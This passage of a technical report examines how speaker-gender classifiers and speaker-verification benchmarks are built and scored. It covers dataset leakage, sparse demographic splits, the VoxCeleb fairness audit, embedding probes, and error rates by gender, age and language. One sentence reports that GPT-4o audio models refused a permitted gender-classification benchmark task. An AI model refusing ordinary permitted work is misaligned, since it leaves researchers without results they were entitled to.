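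Leakage is easy to cause by accident. VCTK, a corpus built for speech synthesis, contains 110 English speakers with various accents who each read about 400 sentences, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. If a random fifth of the clips goes to the test set, each speaker will have roughly 80 clips there and 320 in the training set, so practically every test voice will also be in the training set. Splitting by speaker prevents this by keeping all of a person's clips on one side.

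Random splits of VCTK have another problem, because its speakers were recorded with two microphones. The file names in audEERING's *cstr vctk*, a page documenting the corpus, combine a speaker, a sentence number and a microphone. The same reading of a sentence can therefore exist as two files, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

VoxCeleb is designed so that no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. The 5,994 training speakers are in VoxCeleb2, and the 1,251 test speakers are in VoxCeleb1.

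Leakage affects probes less than classifiers trained on thousands of clips. With two gender labels, the probes of El Assadi and colleagues learn from the clips of at most sixteen people. If those people also appear in the test, they have little effect on a score averaged over hundreds of speakers but a large one if the test has only twenty. The score also depends partly on which eight people represent each gender in training. Leakage can also happen earlier, if the large model that produces the embeddings was trained on a public speech collection that includes the test speakers. That model would not have seen their gender labels, but it might represent their voices better than voices it was not trained on.

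### Gender crossed with accent or age

A test can show whether a classifier works for women with a particular accent only if it includes enough of them, and combining attributes quickly leaves few speakers in each group. VCTK has 13 accent classes and two genders, which makes 26 combinations for 110 people, or about four people each if they were evenly spread. If a builder holds out a fifth of the speakers for testing, the test set has 22 people, so at least four of the 26 combinations have no test speaker. Adding five age bands makes 130 combinations, more than the number of people in the corpus.

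Larger datasets have the same limit because their speakers are concentrated in a few groups. The hardest of VoxCeleb1's three tests groups 1,190 people by gender and nationality. Eleven nationalities would give 22 groups, but only 18 have the five speakers the test requires. The test leaves out Mexican women, New Zealand women, German men and Italian men. Of the 526 women in the test, 456 are American or British.

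Missing combinations of speaker attributes also make scores for men and women harder to compare. If most of the women in a test have one accent and most of the men another, a gap between their scores could come from either gender or accent, even if the test has equal numbers of clips from each gender. To separate the two, the builder would have to give both genders the same mix of accents. That means discarding speakers, so the rarest combination of gender and accent limits the size of the test.

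### Reduced datasets in the MTEB catalogue

MTEB's audio catalogue includes small versions of several gender datasets for testing models quickly. The card documenting each one lists accuracy as the score, so a reader needs the gender proportions to interpret a result. None of the cards gives these proportions or the number of speakers.

| Dataset | Sampling, according to the card | Other details on the card |
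|---|---|---|
| CommonLanguage | Stratified | None about the sample |
| VCTK | Stratified and downsampled | Uniform sampling from the two microphones |
| GLOBE, versions 2 and 3 | Stratified and downsampled | 535 hours of speech, 164 accents |
| VoxPopuli | Subsampled | Male and female labels, five languages |

The paper by El Assadi and colleagues gives clip counts for two of these datasets, about 2,000 for CommonLanguage and 500 for VoxPopuli. The 535 hours listed on the GLOBE cards must describe the full corpus, since that is too much audio for a mini version. The cards have room for more detail, as the bird call card in the same catalogue lists 50 classes with 20 samples each.

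The word "stratified" probably comes from the name of a software function. A checklist in an MTEB pull request on GitHub suggests that contributors save time by applying stratified subsampling to any dataset with more than about 2,048 examples. The function preserves whatever imbalance the source had. GLOBE comes from Common Voice, so its gender subsets could easily be 70% male, in which case always answering "male" would score 70%. They could also be nearly even if GLOBE's builders selected speakers differently, and the cards do not include enough information to tell which is true.

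The word also doesn't specify which attribute the sampling preserved. CommonLanguage and VCTK have separate mini versions for gender and for their other tasks, so the builder probably stratified each by its own label. VoxPopuli's gender and language tasks share one set of 500 clips, and a sample drawn to cover five languages may not have a sensible mix of men and women in each. If the languages are equally represented, each has 100 clips, and a 95% score in one language has a margin of error of at least 4 percentage points.

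Stratifying clips by label does not account for who is speaking. Sampling 2,048 clips from VCTK would give about 19 from each of its 110 speakers, and at a within-speaker correlation of 0.5 they would be about as informative as 210 independent clips. A sample of the same size from a corpus with thousands of contributors could have almost as many speakers as clips and be several times as informative, but the cards describe both samples in the same words.

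CommonLanguage's card leaves the labels unclear. Its description consists of "Gender Classification" and a sentence about subsampling. Several of the models that El Assadi and colleagues tested on the dataset scored almost exactly 33%, which is what guessing gives with three labels. With two labels, guessing gives 50%. The dataset therefore probably has a third gender label, in which case the task is not the male-or-female test that its name suggests. The card also lists English as the only language, although the catalogue uses CommonLanguage for a language identification task, which needs more than one.

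In the February 2026 version of the catalogue, the card for VCTK's accent task has the wrong description. It begins "Gender classification from CSTR-VCTK dataset" and repeats the gender task's description word for word. The card links to an accent dataset, so the text was probably copied by mistake. Anyone who trusted it would read accent scores as gender scores and conclude that models are much worse at classifying gender than they are.

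The missing facts would take minutes to add for at least one of these datasets. VCTK's metadata lists the speaker, age, gender, accent and microphone for every clip, so a short script could count the clips and speakers under each label.

### Pairs of speakers in verification tests

A speaker verification test consists of pairs of recordings. Some pairs come from one person, and the rest, called impostor pairs, come from two different people. The choice of impostor pairs can change the score more than the choice of system.

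Men's and women's voices are usually easy to tell apart, so a speaker verification system rarely accepts a man's voice as a match for a woman's. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 4% of same-gender impostor pairs and 0.2% of cross-gender pairs. Its false acceptance rate is (4 + 0.2)/2 = 2.1% on a list with half of each, and 4% on a list with only same-gender pairs. A reader who saw these two figures in different papers would think they came from two systems, one almost twice as good as the other.

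If women are a share *w* of the speakers, two people drawn at random have the same gender with probability *w*² + (1 − *w*)². For VoxCeleb1, where 45% of the speakers are women, that is 50.5%. In a test with 90% men, it would be 82%, and the same system would have a false acceptance rate of 3.3%. Recruiting more women for that test would lower the false acceptance rate without any change to the system, until half the speakers were women.

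Testing on random pairs also makes gaps between men and women look smaller. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 6% of pairs of women, 2% of pairs of men and 0.2% of mixed pairs. On a same-gender list, the gap is 4 points. If the pairs are drawn at random from VoxCeleb1's speakers, more than half of the impostors for each woman are men, whom the system rejects easily. The false acceptance rates fall to 2.8% for women and 1.2% for men, and the gap shrinks to 1.6 points.

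Researchers use three lists of pairs from VoxCeleb1. Half of the pairs in each come from the same person.

| List | Speakers | Pairs | How the builders chose the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 40 | 37,720 | People whose names start with E |
| VoxCeleb1-E | 1,251 | 579,818 | Random pairs from the whole dataset |
| VoxCeleb1-H | 1,190 | 550,894 | Same gender and nationality, at least five speakers per group |

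The speakers whose names start with E are in the original test, not in list E. Choosing speakers by the first letter of their names is a poor way to get a mixed group, because names are related to language and culture.

The original test has roughly 19,000 impostor pairs, but they all come from 40 people, who can form only 780 different combinations of two speakers. Fifteen of the 40 are women, so at most 105 of those combinations are between women. Hutiri and Ding plotted the test's false acceptances against its false rejections at every threshold and got a jagged curve, which they took as a sign that the test is too small for a valid evaluation.

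List H was the hardest, as expected from the arithmetic. Over most of the useful range of thresholds, the curves for the original test and list E were close together, and the curve for list H was well above both. Hutiri and Ding object to calling H the "hard" list because the label implies that random pairs are the normal case, but people who share a voice assistant usually share a language and an accent.

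### Hutiri and Ding's audit of the VoxCeleb challenge

The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge began in 2019 and drew several hundred entries in its first three years. Hutiri and Ding audited the two models that its organisers supplied as a starting point. One has 8 million parameters and is designed for accuracy, and the other has 1.4 million and is designed for speed. Both were trained on VoxCeleb2, which has more men than women. Americans are the largest nationality in it, at 29% of the speakers.

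Hutiri and Ding recount a 2013 evaluation of speaker recognition on mobile devices in which all 12 systems did worse on women, with error rates 49% higher on average. They add that after the field adopted neural networks, researchers largely stopped reporting results by group.

They ran each model on the three lists and assigned every pair to a group by the gender and nationality of the enrolled speaker, the person the system was supposed to recognise. They then computed a cost that combines the two kinds of error:

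cost = 0.05 × false rejection rate + 0.95 × false acceptance rate

The weights come from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology formula that assumes one attempt in twenty is genuine. Hutiri and Ding picked the threshold with the lowest cost over all the pairs, as a company might when setting up a product. Each group's cost at that threshold is then divided by the overall cost, and a ratio above 1 means the system performs worse for that group than overall. These are some of the results for the larger model on list H.

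| Group | Speakers | Cost ÷ overall cost | False acceptances ÷ US men's | False rejections ÷ US men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| US women | 368 | 0.92 | 2.05 | 0.93 |
| UK men | 127 | 0.95 | 3.53 | 0.70 |
| UK women | 88 | 1.46 | 7.85 | 0.62 |
| Canadian men | 29 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Canadian women | 25 | 1.45 | 3.15 | 1.47 |
| Indian men | 15 | 1.22 | 6.69 | 0.50 |
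| Indian women | 11 | 2.58 | 13.04 | 1.25 |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 2.57 | 6.09 | 2.52 |

Seven of the nine groups of women had a cost above the average, compared with three of the nine groups of men. The exceptions were American and Irish women. Hutiri and Ding mention only the Americans in their text, but their table gives the five Irish women a ratio of 0.71, one of the best results.

The error ratios in the last two columns are almost certainly relative to US men, the largest group. Hutiri and Ding describe them as relative to the average and conclude that Indian women face 13 times the average rate of false acceptances. That cannot be right, because US men have a ratio of exactly 1 for both errors but a cost ratio of 0.84. The cost is a weighted sum of the two error rates, so a group with average rates would have an average cost. The published costs imply that US men had about 0.1% false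 acceptances and 11% false rejections, and Indian women about 1.4% and 14%, assuming the usual scaling in which rejecting everybody has a cost of 1.

So a woman in the Indian group is a little more likely than an American man to be locked out, and much more likely to have another Indian woman accepted in her place. False acceptances are also high among Indian men, which suggests that gender is only part of the reason. The evidence is thin, because eleven women can form only 55 impostor pairings, and two or three pairs of similar voices could account for much of the figure.

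The overall gender gap depends on how one averages the groups. If each group has equal weight, the mean cost ratio is 1.43 for women and 1.06 for men, a difference of 35%, but five Italian women then count as much as 368 Americans. Weighting each group by its number of speakers, so that every speaker counts equally, gives 1.09 for women and 0.90 for men, a difference of 22%.

Hutiri and Ding also estimated how much each group would gain from its own threshold by dividing the group's detection cost at the shared threshold by its lowest possible detection cost. The mean ratio was 1.37 for women and 1.09 for men. This finding is more fragile than the gap itself, because Italian women, with five speakers and a ratio of 2.65, pull up the women's mean. Weighted by number of speakers, the means are 1.10 for women and 1.07 for men. Separate thresholds would also require the system to know a caller's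 gender and nationality in advance, which Hutiri and Ding acknowledge is usually impossible and could reduce privacy.

The smaller model had no clear overall effect on the disparities. It widened the gap between men and women among British, American and Irish speakers, narrowed it among Norwegians and left it about the same among Australians, Indians and Canadians.

The selection of speakers for VoxCeleb1 began long before anyone listed the test pairs. The speakers are celebrities from a face recognition dataset, whose builders took the most searched names in two online databases. An automatic pipeline then found their videos and kept a clip only if software recognised the speaker's face. Face recognition makes more mistakes on some groups than others, so people it fails on are more likely to be missing from a test of voices. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem with software that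 works out who is speaking when. It can merge or drop child speakers because its assumptions come from adult conversation.

The nationality groups are rough as well. VoxCeleb's makers used citizenship, taken from Wikipedia, as a stand-in for accent, although a country's citizens may have many accents and first languages. Although list H is difficult, none of its pairs were chosen because the two people are related. A voice assistant in a family home has to tell a mother from her daughter, and Hutiri and Ding point out that none of the three lists measures how well a system distinguishes relatives.

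## How gender classifiers work and what their scores measure

A gender classifier turns a recording into numbers and applies a rule to them. The simplest classifiers use one number, the speaker's pitch. Newer ones use hundreds of numbers from a neural network. An audio language model uses no explicit rule and writes its answer in words.

### A pitch threshold

To apply the 150 Hz rule, a program first finds the pitch. It cuts the recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and shifts a copy of each slice against the original until the two line up. If they line up after a shift of 5 milliseconds, the wave repeats every 5 milliseconds and the pitch is 200 Hz. The program ignores slices in which the vocal folds are not vibrating, such as silences and "s" sounds, averages the pitch of the rest and compares the result with 150 Hz.

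The rule classifies about 95% of adults correctly if each speaker's average pitch is reliable, but many benchmark clips last only a few seconds. If the average pitch of one sentence typically differs from the speaker's usual pitch by 15 Hz, the standard deviation in the University of Sydney's figures grows from 21 to 26 Hz for men and from 28 to 32 Hz for women. The error rate then rises from about 5% to 9% for men and from 4% to 6% for women.

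Telephone speech is even harder to classify. In the phone interviews mentioned earlier, women averaged 171 Hz and men 133 Hz. Assuming the Sydney standard deviations, a 150 Hz cutoff would mislabel about 21% of the men and 23% of the women. Moving the cutoff would mostly shift errors from one group to the other.

Pitch also can't be measured in whispered speech, and programs can measure it incorrectly in voiced speech. For example, a wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds also repeats every 10, so a program that picks the longer interval will report 100 Hz for a woman whose pitch is 200 Hz.

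Before neural networks, researchers added other measurements, including formants. A simple way to combine pitch with formant spacing is to score how far each lies from a midpoint between men and women:

score = (pitch − 150)/50 + (spacing − 1,100)/80

A positive score means "female". A woman with a pitch of 140 Hz and a formant spacing of 1,180 Hz scores −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8, so this rule corrects the pitch threshold's error. Formants are difficult to measure in high voices because a voice has energy mainly at multiples of its pitch. At a pitch of 300 Hz, the software has to locate each formant from points 300 Hz apart.

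### A probe on embeddings

A probe uses the same kind of weighted sum, but a program learns the weights from labelled clips. For an embedding of *d* numbers, *x*₁ to *x*_d, logistic regression computes

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d

and converts *z* into a probability of "female", 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which is above one half when *z* is positive. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. The model that produced the embedding does not change.

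El Assadi and colleagues compared 53 models this way in the Massive Audio Embedding Benchmark (MAEB), published in February 2026. They cut each recording to at most 30 seconds. Most speech models produce a separate list of numbers for each short slice of sound, and the researchers averaged these lists into one embedding (mean pooling). For audio language models, they used the last list instead. Each gender probe was trained on eight clips per class, or 16 in total.

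Two of the gender tests, IEMOCAP and VoxPopuli, have clear male and female labels. IEMOCAP consists of about 10,000 clips of ten actors performing emotional conversations. The VoxPopuli test uses 500 clips in five languages, which are also used for a language identification test. Gender accuracy on IEMOCAP ranged from 50.1% to 93.6%. The lowest score is no better than guessing if the classes are equal in size.

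| Model | What its makers trained it for | VoxPopuli gender | VoxPopuli language | IEMOCAP gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP-htsat-unfused | Matching sounds to text descriptions | 94.4 | 30.0 | 92.6 |
| larger_clap_general | Matching sounds to text descriptions | 84.6 | 84.6 | 89.3 |
| VGGish | Classifying everyday sounds | 82.0 | 32.0 | 91.5 |
| HuBERT-base | Predicting hidden parts of speech | 76.4 | 67.6 | 76.2 |
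| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Answering questions about audio | 68.2 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Whisper-medium | Transcribing speech | 59.2 | 99.4 | 76.1 |

CLAP-htsat-unfused and Whisper-medium show nearly opposite patterns on VoxPopuli. CLAP scores only 30.0% on identifying which of five languages is spoken, where guessing gives about 20%, and Whisper scores only 59.2% on gender, where guessing gives about 50%. A plausible reason is that Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, which rewards ignoring who is speaking, whereas CLAP was trained on descriptions of everyday sounds, which often mention that a man or a woman is talking.

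El Assadi and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between acoustic and linguistic information. Their table suggests a weaker tendency, because larger_clap_general scored 84.6% on both the gender and language tests, and some models did badly on both. Encodec, an audio compression model, scored 50.2% on gender and 25.6% on language. A model can hold a good deal of both kinds of information, although none of the 53 was excellent at both under this protocol.

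The benchmark also tests whether embeddings fall into male and female groups without labels. A program sorts the clips into two clusters, and a score called V-measure is 100 if the clusters match the genders perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The best model scored 52.7 on VoxPopuli, and most scored below 1. HuBERT-base scored 0.07, even though a probe on the same embeddings got 76.4% of clips right. Clustering picks out whatever varies most, which in a multilingual set could well be the language. The CLAP model trained on music and speech scored 71.3 on a set of VoxCeleb clips but 3.8 on VoxPopuli.

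### What a low probe score shows

Embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers per clip, and with 15 or more, a flat boundary can practically always separate 16 clips perfectly, no matter which ones are labeled female. The probe therefore fits its training data even when it has learned the wrong pattern. If most of the eight women speak German and most of the eight men speak French, it may learn to separate German from French.

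A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the average male and female embeddings are *D* standard deviations apart in one direction, and the other directions contain only random variation of the same size. Suppose also that the probe puts its boundary halfway between the average male and the average female training clip. With *n* training clips per gender, its expected accuracy is roughly

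Φ( *D*² / (2√(*D*² + 2*d*/*n*)) )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. With unlimited training clips this becomes Φ(*D*/2), which is 97.7% when *D* is 4. The table gives the accuracy for the same *D* with fewer clips.

| Training clips per gender | Embedding of 384 numbers | Embedding of 1,280 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78% | 67% |
| 100 | 95% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

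In this example, an embedding that could support a nearly perfect gender classifier scores 67% with eight clips per gender. Real embeddings do not vary equally in every direction, so the table illustrates the size of the effect but does not predict any model's score.

Whisper's results partly fit the pattern. Its five sizes have embeddings of 384, 512, 768, 1,024 and 1,280 numbers, and their gender scores on VoxPopuli fall with each increase in size, from 66.6% for the smallest to 53.0% for the largest. Larger versions may discard more information about the speaker, or their longer embeddings may make a 16-clip probe less reliable. Scores on IEMOCAP do not fall steadily, since the second-largest version did best there.

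Other tests have found much more gender information in the same families of models. *S-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a new speech model, reports linear probe scores on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings of 99.5% for HuBERT and 96.3% for WavLM, a similar model from Microsoft. These scores show that both models clearly retain gender information. In the MAEB gender tests, every version of HuBERT scored below 77% and every version of WavLM below 72%. Clean English audiobooks are easier to classify than parliamentary speech or acted emotion, so the number of training clips may not explain the whole difference.

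A probe for speaker gender on the 7B version of Qwen2-Audio scored 68.2% on VoxPopuli, but the Instruct version scored 99 on VoxCeleb in *AudioBench* when asked for the speaker's gender directly. Although the versions and recordings differ, a model can hardly answer correctly 99% of the time without representing gender somewhere.

A probe can use only the information in the embedding it receives, so it matters where in the model gender is encoded. El Assadi and colleagues took most embeddings from a model's final layer, and gender may be easier to read in an earlier one. Averaging over time can also hide gender information. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* replaces the average with a probe that learns which moments of the recording to attend to, followed by a single linear layer. MAEB also includes versions of WavLM adapted for speaker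 verification, a task that should favour information about the voice, but their scores are identical to the ordinary version's on every test. The probes probably received embeddings from a part of the network that the adaptation had not changed.

A more powerful probe can overfit its training clips or learn the task itself, so that its score reflects the probe more than the embedding. The choice of probe can also change which model scores highest. In *S-JEPA*, WavLM beat the paper's new model at identifying speech sounds by 86.1% to 82.8% with a linear probe, but the new model won by about half a percentage point when the probe was a small neural network.

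A low MAEB score therefore helps someone with 16 labelled clips choose an embedding for a gender classifier, but it is poor evidence about privacy. A company that stored Whisper embeddings could not cite the 59.2% to assure users that nobody could recover their gender, because anyone with a few thousand labelled clips might do much better.

### A network trained for the task

One way to use more labelled data is to keep the embedding and train a larger classifier on top. *AfriSpeech Gender-ID*, a classifier for African languages, does this, according to its model card. A speaker verification model turns each clip into 512 numbers, and a small neural network with about 33,000 weights uses them to label the speaker "male" or "female". The small network was trained on 275,862 clips, roughly 17,000 times as many as an MAEB gender probe gets.

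The card reports 93.6% accuracy on a test set of 28,498 clips, but 97.6% on a sample of 2,215 test clips in 22 languages. If every clip came from a different speaker, chance would normally change the accuracy on a sample of that size by about one point. So the sample was probably easier than the full test set, perhaps because it had a similar number of clips for each language.

Five public gender classifiers scored between 91.1% and 94.0% on the same clips as a sixth model, which beat each of them by at least 3.6 points. None of the five had trained on African speech, so the sixth model's lead may come from having trained on recordings similar to the test clips rather than from a better design.

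*MERaLiON-GR*, a model for English and Southeast Asian languages, also adapts the speech model itself. It keeps the original weights of a 24-layer network fixed and trains small added matrices that modify what the layers do. This technique, low-rank adaptation, needs far less computing than retraining the whole network. The model then learns how much each layer's output should count, instead of relying on the last one. A second network, adapted from speaker recognition, condenses the combined output into an embedding, and a final layer gives one score for "female" and one for "male".

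The training clips for *MERaLiON-GR* came from VoxCeleb1 and a large collection of Singaporean speech. If one gender has more training clips, a network can lower its average error by favouring that gender. *MERaLiON-GR* counters this with a weighted loss of −*w* log *p* for each clip, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label and *w* is larger for the rarer gender.

The finished model scored 98.9% on IEMOCAP, compared with 93.6% for the best MAEB probe. The probe had an advantage because its 16 training clips came from the same ten actors as the test clips. The model was trained without any IEMOCAP clips, but on a far larger and more varied set of voices.

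### Asking an audio language model

An audio language model can classify a speaker's gender without training on clips labelled for that task. The user gives it a recording and asks it to choose between "male" and "female", and the model writes a reply. A program then has to convert the reply into a label before it can be scored.

*SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages with 13,599 gender clips. The program searches each reply for words from a list in English and the local language. A careless search for "male" would also match "female".

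Liao and colleagues then compute macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two genders. For each gender, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that gender that match the clip's label, and recall is the share of clips with that label that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On a set with 70% male labels, a program that always answers "male" has 70% accuracy, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because its F1 is 0.82 for men and 0 for women.

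Scores from prompting can vary sharply between datasets. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) prompted eight speech models to choose from the possible categories and checked their answers against the labels. Most models identified gender well, but Step-Audio2 did poorly on female speakers in two sets of synthetic speech about health and products, though it did well on a third set of recordings. Voxtral had trouble with male speakers in the same two sets.

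A speaker's words can also interfere with gender classification. A language model takes in both what the speaker says and how they sound, and it can confuse the two. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) examines this confusion in models that reply in speech. A pitch threshold avoids the problem because it doesn't use the words, so a mention of pregnancy, for example, wouldn't affect the result.

### Google's comparison of CLAP and Gemini

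*Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, a May 2026 paper by Google researchers, compared a CLAP model with several Gemini models on gender classification. The researchers gave the Gemini models each audio file with a list of labels and asked them to choose the most suitable one or reply that none fitted. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio models refused the task.

The researchers used two datasets. Simple Voice Questions contains spoken questions in 17 languages, recorded in quiet conditions and with background speech, media or traffic noise. Speech-MASSIVE contains spoken requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, in 12 languages. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means the paper has no result.

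| Model | Simple Voice Questions | Speech-MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|
| LAION CLAP | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.1 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 97.6 |

CLAP beat every Gemini model on Simple Voice Questions, though it is much smaller. On Speech-MASSIVE, it lost to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The reversal can be seen directly only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers did not report results for 2.5 Pro or 3 Flash on both datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed CLAP by 3.9 points on Simple Voice Questions and led it by 0.9 points on Speech-MASSIVE.

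One possible reason is that Speech-MASSIVE may have been in the Gemini models' training data. The Google researchers say they do not know whether it was, but they suspect so because the models did unusually well at classifying the purpose of each request in that dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the category names as coming from it.

That is fairly weak evidence about gender, because the categories and sentences in Speech-MASSIVE come from an older text dataset, and a model could know them without having received any of the recordings. To do better on gender, it would need to have learned something about the speakers' voices, for instance by training on the audio with its gender labels. The researchers also suspect that a Gemini embedding model, which they used for text search, had been exposed to material related to Simple Voice Questions. Even if such exposure raised the Gemini language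 models' gender scores on that dataset, those models still scored lower than CLAP.

A simpler explanation is that the Simple Voice Questions recordings are harder to classify. CLAP's error rate also rose, from 4.8% on Speech-MASSIVE to 9.0% on Simple Voice Questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's more than tripled, from 3.9% to 12.9%. CLAP's training on a wide range of everyday sounds may have made it better at picking out a voice in traffic. The Gemini models may also be weaker in some of the 17 languages, or may have replied more often that no label fit.

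Grammar could have helped the Gemini models on some Speech-MASSIVE requests, since in languages such as Polish and Russian a speaker's past-tense verbs reveal their gender. Running a text-only model on the transcripts, as *AudioBench* did on VoxCeleb, would measure that effect. Testing the models on recordings made after their training would be the most direct way to check whether they had already seen the data. Without these checks, it is clear that the ranking depends on the dataset, but not why.

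### What a high score establishes

A high score means that a classifier can separate a particular set of recordings by their gender labels, but it may rely partly on cues other than the voice. If most of the women in a corpus used phones and most of the men used studio microphones, a classifier could score well by recognising the microphone. Testing it on a second corpus with different equipment would reveal this, so results on several datasets are more informative than a very high result on one.

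An overall score cannot show whether a classifier is equally accurate for every group. Even balanced accuracy is 95% both for a classifier that gets 95% of each gender right and for one that gets 99% of men and 91% of women right. Neither balanced accuracy nor macro-F1 would show if most of the errors were on older women or on speakers with a particular accent.

A classifier's test score doesn't show how accurate it is on kinds of voices the test left out. Suppose a classifier scores 98% on a test with only adult speakers, and a company uses it on calls of which 10% come from children. If it stays 98% accurate on adults but is right about half the time on children, its accuracy on all calls is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 93%.

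A classifier that can answer only "male" or "female" misclassifies every non-binary speaker, even if its score is high. *AfriSpeech Gender-ID* used only clips whose labels could be reduced to male or female, and *SEA-SpeechBench* accepts only those two answers.

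## Which speakers are misclassified

Most gender classifiers come with a single accuracy figure for all speakers. A few studies break accuracy down by group, but they use different recordings and different definitions of a correct answer, so their error rates are hard to compare.

### Women and men

In *Voice Passing*, Doukhan, Devauchelle and colleagues (2024) built gender classifiers for French and tested them on television and radio speech from 122 women and 165 men. They trained small classifiers on speaker embeddings from an existing model, using different collections of speech. For each version, they published the average accuracy and the difference in accuracy between men and women, which together give the accuracy for each gender.

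| Training data | Men (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb2 (mostly English interviews) | 99.0 | 93.2 |
| French television news | 98.0 | 96.7 |
| French part of Common Voice | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| All three | 98.9 | 97.4 |

The researchers had discarded male speakers until each training set had as many women as men, and they chose when to stop training by a measure that penalised any difference between the genders. The version trained on VoxCeleb2 still misclassified 6.8% of the women's speech and 1.0% of the men's, so equal numbers in training do not guarantee equal accuracy. A small gap between the genders does not always mean fewer errors on women either. The Common Voice version has almost no gap, but it makes more than twice as many errors on women as the version trained on all three collections.

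Audio language models can have much larger gaps. *Ti-Audio* (2026), which introduces a speech model for Tibetan, also tests two general models on speaker gender. Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 90.4% of the male samples but only 66.7% of the female ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-omni-flash correctly classified all of the male samples and 99.3% of the female ones, so Tibetan women's voices are not unusually hard to classify. The paper does not report how many speakers were in this test.

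### Children and older people

*Automated Sex Classification of Children's Voices* (Chen, Togneri and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of about 1,100 schoolchildren in Oregon, with a separate model for each year of age. Each model took 94 acoustic measurements as input, including pitch, loudness and estimates of vocal tract length. A child's predicted sex was the majority vote over their clips. The table gives the mean of the F1 scores for girls and boys.

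| Age | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 88 | 89 | 114 | 115 | 91 | 99 | 112 | 97 | 99 | 108 | 104 |
| Mean F1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

With about 100 children at each age, the margin of error is around 8 points, so the dip at seven could be chance. The rise from an average of 0.79 for ages up to eleven to 0.93 from age thirteen is more convincing. Below age twelve, no group of measurements carried as much as 10% of the weight in the models' decisions. At thirteen, pitch and a closely related measure carried 31%.

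Models for wider age bands did worse. One for ages five to eight scored 0.71, lower than any of the four single-year models. Chen and colleagues think boys' and girls' voices go through similar changes at different ages, so a younger boy can sound like an older girl. A child's exact age is rarely available in everyday use, so 0.71 is the more realistic figure for young children.

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification*, reported much higher scores using wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns from unlabelled speech: 98.2% on American children aged six to eleven and 95.0% on British children aged four to fourteen. The American result may not hold for new children. Only 76 children supplied the 5,180 clips, and the researchers do not say whether their 70/30 split put clips from the same child in both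 the training and test sets. They also tried every layer of four versions of the network and reported the best, apparently chosen by its score on the test clips. The British test had 60 children but only 129 clips, and its oldest speakers were teenagers, who are easier to classify.

Among adults, age affects accuracy most clearly for women. These are the accuracies of the classifier that Doukhan and colleagues trained on all three collections.

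| Age | Men (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20–35 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| 36–50 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| 51–65 | 99.8 | 96.7 |
| Over 65 | 98.2 | 93.9 |

Women's error rate rises with age from 0.2% to 6.1%, while men's stays below 2%. This fits the fall in women's pitch as they get older, but the test has only about 30 women in each age band, so two or three difficult voices could account for the 6.1%. In the Common Voice version, accuracy fell with age for both sexes, from 97.3% in the youngest band to 89.0% in the oldest for women and from 95.2% to 91.7% for men.

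*Whose Voice Speaks Volumes?* also examines the effect of age, using a simpler network that misclassifies 10% of recordings overall.

### Languages and accents

*Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents classifiers for several speaker attributes, trained on English recordings. The best sex classifier correctly labeled 98.0% of test clips. *MERaLiON-GR*, published in August 2026, compares its own classifier with Vox-Profile on 15 public test sets in eight languages.

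The comparison also includes an audio language model from the same Singapore team, which had to reply "Female" or "Male". For eight of the sets, the team also ran this model with both the recording and the gender predicted by MERaLiON-GR. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means the paper has no result.

| Language | Test set | Vox-Profile | MERaLiON-GR | Audio language model | Same model, given the predicted gender |
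|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | FLEURS | 99.7 | 100.0 | 49.6 | 97.3 |
| English | IEMOCAP | 97.3 | 98.9 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| English | Common Voice | 92.6 | 93.9 | 52.1 | – |
| Chinese | Common Voice | 96.1 | 98.1 | 64.8 | – |
| Malay | SMALDUSC | 97.6 | 93.2 | 57.1 | 98.3 |
| Tamil | OpenSLR | 98.3 | 100.0 | 53.7 | – |
| Tamil | EmoTa | 94.4 | 99.2 | 70.0 | 92.3 |
| Tamil | Common Voice | 92.3 | 94.0 | 51.6 | 89.3 |
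| Thai | THAI-SER | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.1 | – |
| Thai | Thai Elderly | 96.6 | 100.0 | 72.2 | – |
| Thai | Common Voice | 96.5 | 97.9 | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| Vietnamese | Common Voice | 96.1 | 99.2 | 36.1 | 96.1 |
| Indonesian | IndoWave | 95.3 | 98.3 | 71.0 | – |
| Indonesian | Common Voice | 95.0 | 97.4 | 50.0 | – |
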